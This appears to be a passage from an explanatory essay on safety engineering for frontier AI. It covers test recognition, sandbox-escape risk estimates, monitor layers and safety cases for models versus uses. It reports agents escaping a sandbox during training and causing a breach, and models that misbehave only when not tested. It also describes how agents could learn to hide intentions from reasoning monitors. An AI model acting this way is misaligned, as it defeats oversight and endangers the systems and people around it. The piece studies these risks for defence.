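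Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises tests, and set thresholds that would block further training. A calculation shows why tracking this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 200 runs, but never when it recognises a test. Testers do 3,000 runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises none of them as tests, it has almost no chance of passing. If it recognises 99% of them, only 30 runs can reveal misbehaviour, and it has an 86% chance of passing.

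Neither OpenAI's introduction to the guidelines nor The Indian Express's account gives a tolerable probability of failure. Peter Ladkin had explained the difficulty years earlier in a mailing-list post, *Failure Modes in ML* (2019), where he argued that security risk has no well-defined probability that anyone could hope to measure. He proposed dividing an attack into five stages and estimating how likely an attack that reaches one stage is to reach the next.

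Developers could estimate the risk of harm from a training run by multiplying the probabilities of each step that leads to it. Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in 1 run in 100, 1 attempt in 10 succeeds, and the monitors fail to stop 1 in 20 successful escapes in time. Harm then follows in 1 run in 20,000. The steps don't have to be independent, but developers have to measure the monitors' failure rate on agents skilled enough to escape. If they test on less skilled agents, the estimate will be too optimistic.

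Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident through an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, which would have given people time to act. This is limited evidence about the monitors, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it improved the system, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor. An incident in September is better evidence, because the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, while training was still under way.

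In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common standards for the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. These levels would be based mainly on how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. They could determine when a company has to make a safety case, but not how low the risk has to be. OpenAI left open who would enforce the standards.

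### Ordinary security engineering and what is new

Most of OpenAI's measures would be familiar to a security engineer. Companies already run untrusted programs on isolated machines, disconnect sensitive networks from the internet, keep records that nobody can alter, and pay people to attack their defences. They also know that one barrier isn't enough. OpenAI drew the same lesson from July and now describes four layers of protection. This is progress by the standard of Bloomfield and Rushby, who complained in 2024 that none of the company or government frameworks they examined mentioned independent guards or defence in depth.

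Engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of these layers, because, as with the two-channel systems described earlier, a common cause could defeat several of them at once. For example, some of OpenAI's monitors are models that read an agent's written reasoning, which OpenAI accepts works better when the agent writes down its intention to cheat. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, it may teach the agent to hide such intentions without removing them. One training mistake could then weaken both the agent's alignment and the monitor meant to catch its failures. To address this, the September guidelines don't let automated graders see the reasoning.

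Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments that rule out a danger. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. This is much stronger evidence than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. OpenAI aims for something similar by training its frontier models without live internet access. But unlike a reactor, which can't add material to its own core, an agent may find a connection that the engineers overlooked.

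Companies have long had to guard against dishonest employees who know their defences, which is a precedent for guarding against an AI system that searches for gaps. But an AI system can improve much more between security reviews than an employee usually does, and it can run as 1,200 copies. Training can also change both what the system does and how much its tests and written reasoning reveal about it at once. Security engineers can supply many of the barriers, but they have no established way to show that these will hold against the next model.

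### Safety of a use or safety of a model

Many safety engineers would object to making a safety case for a model, because hazards lie in a system's surroundings and a model has none until somebody deploys it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software separately from its function in a particular aircraft. Khlaaf similarly notes that regulators approve a particular aircraft design, and nobody expects them to assess a "generic" vehicle for every possible use. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general-purpose model for all conceivable tasks.

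This objection is right about a claim such as "this model is safe". As the dose example shows, the same model could be acceptable for general questions and dangerous in a hospital. Engines are a partial exception, because a regulator can approve an engine before knowing every aircraft it will power. But an engine has a defined function and stated operating limits, and a language model has nothing comparable.

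The July breach happened before any customer had chosen a use for the model, so safety work can't wait for the application developer. That doesn't refute the objection, because an evaluation is itself a use. Its surroundings include the developer's computers and any outside network the agents can reach, and engineers can analyse the hazards there. OpenAI's proposed safety cases make sense as arguments about particular training runs behind particular safeguards, but they would not show that the finished model is safe for a hospital.

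The hospital would need its own safety case, which would depend on a model that another company controls. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may update a model without telling the organisations that use it. A hospital could test a dosing assistant thoroughly, write a careful safety case and discover a month later that the supplier had changed the model and the case no longer described the one in use.
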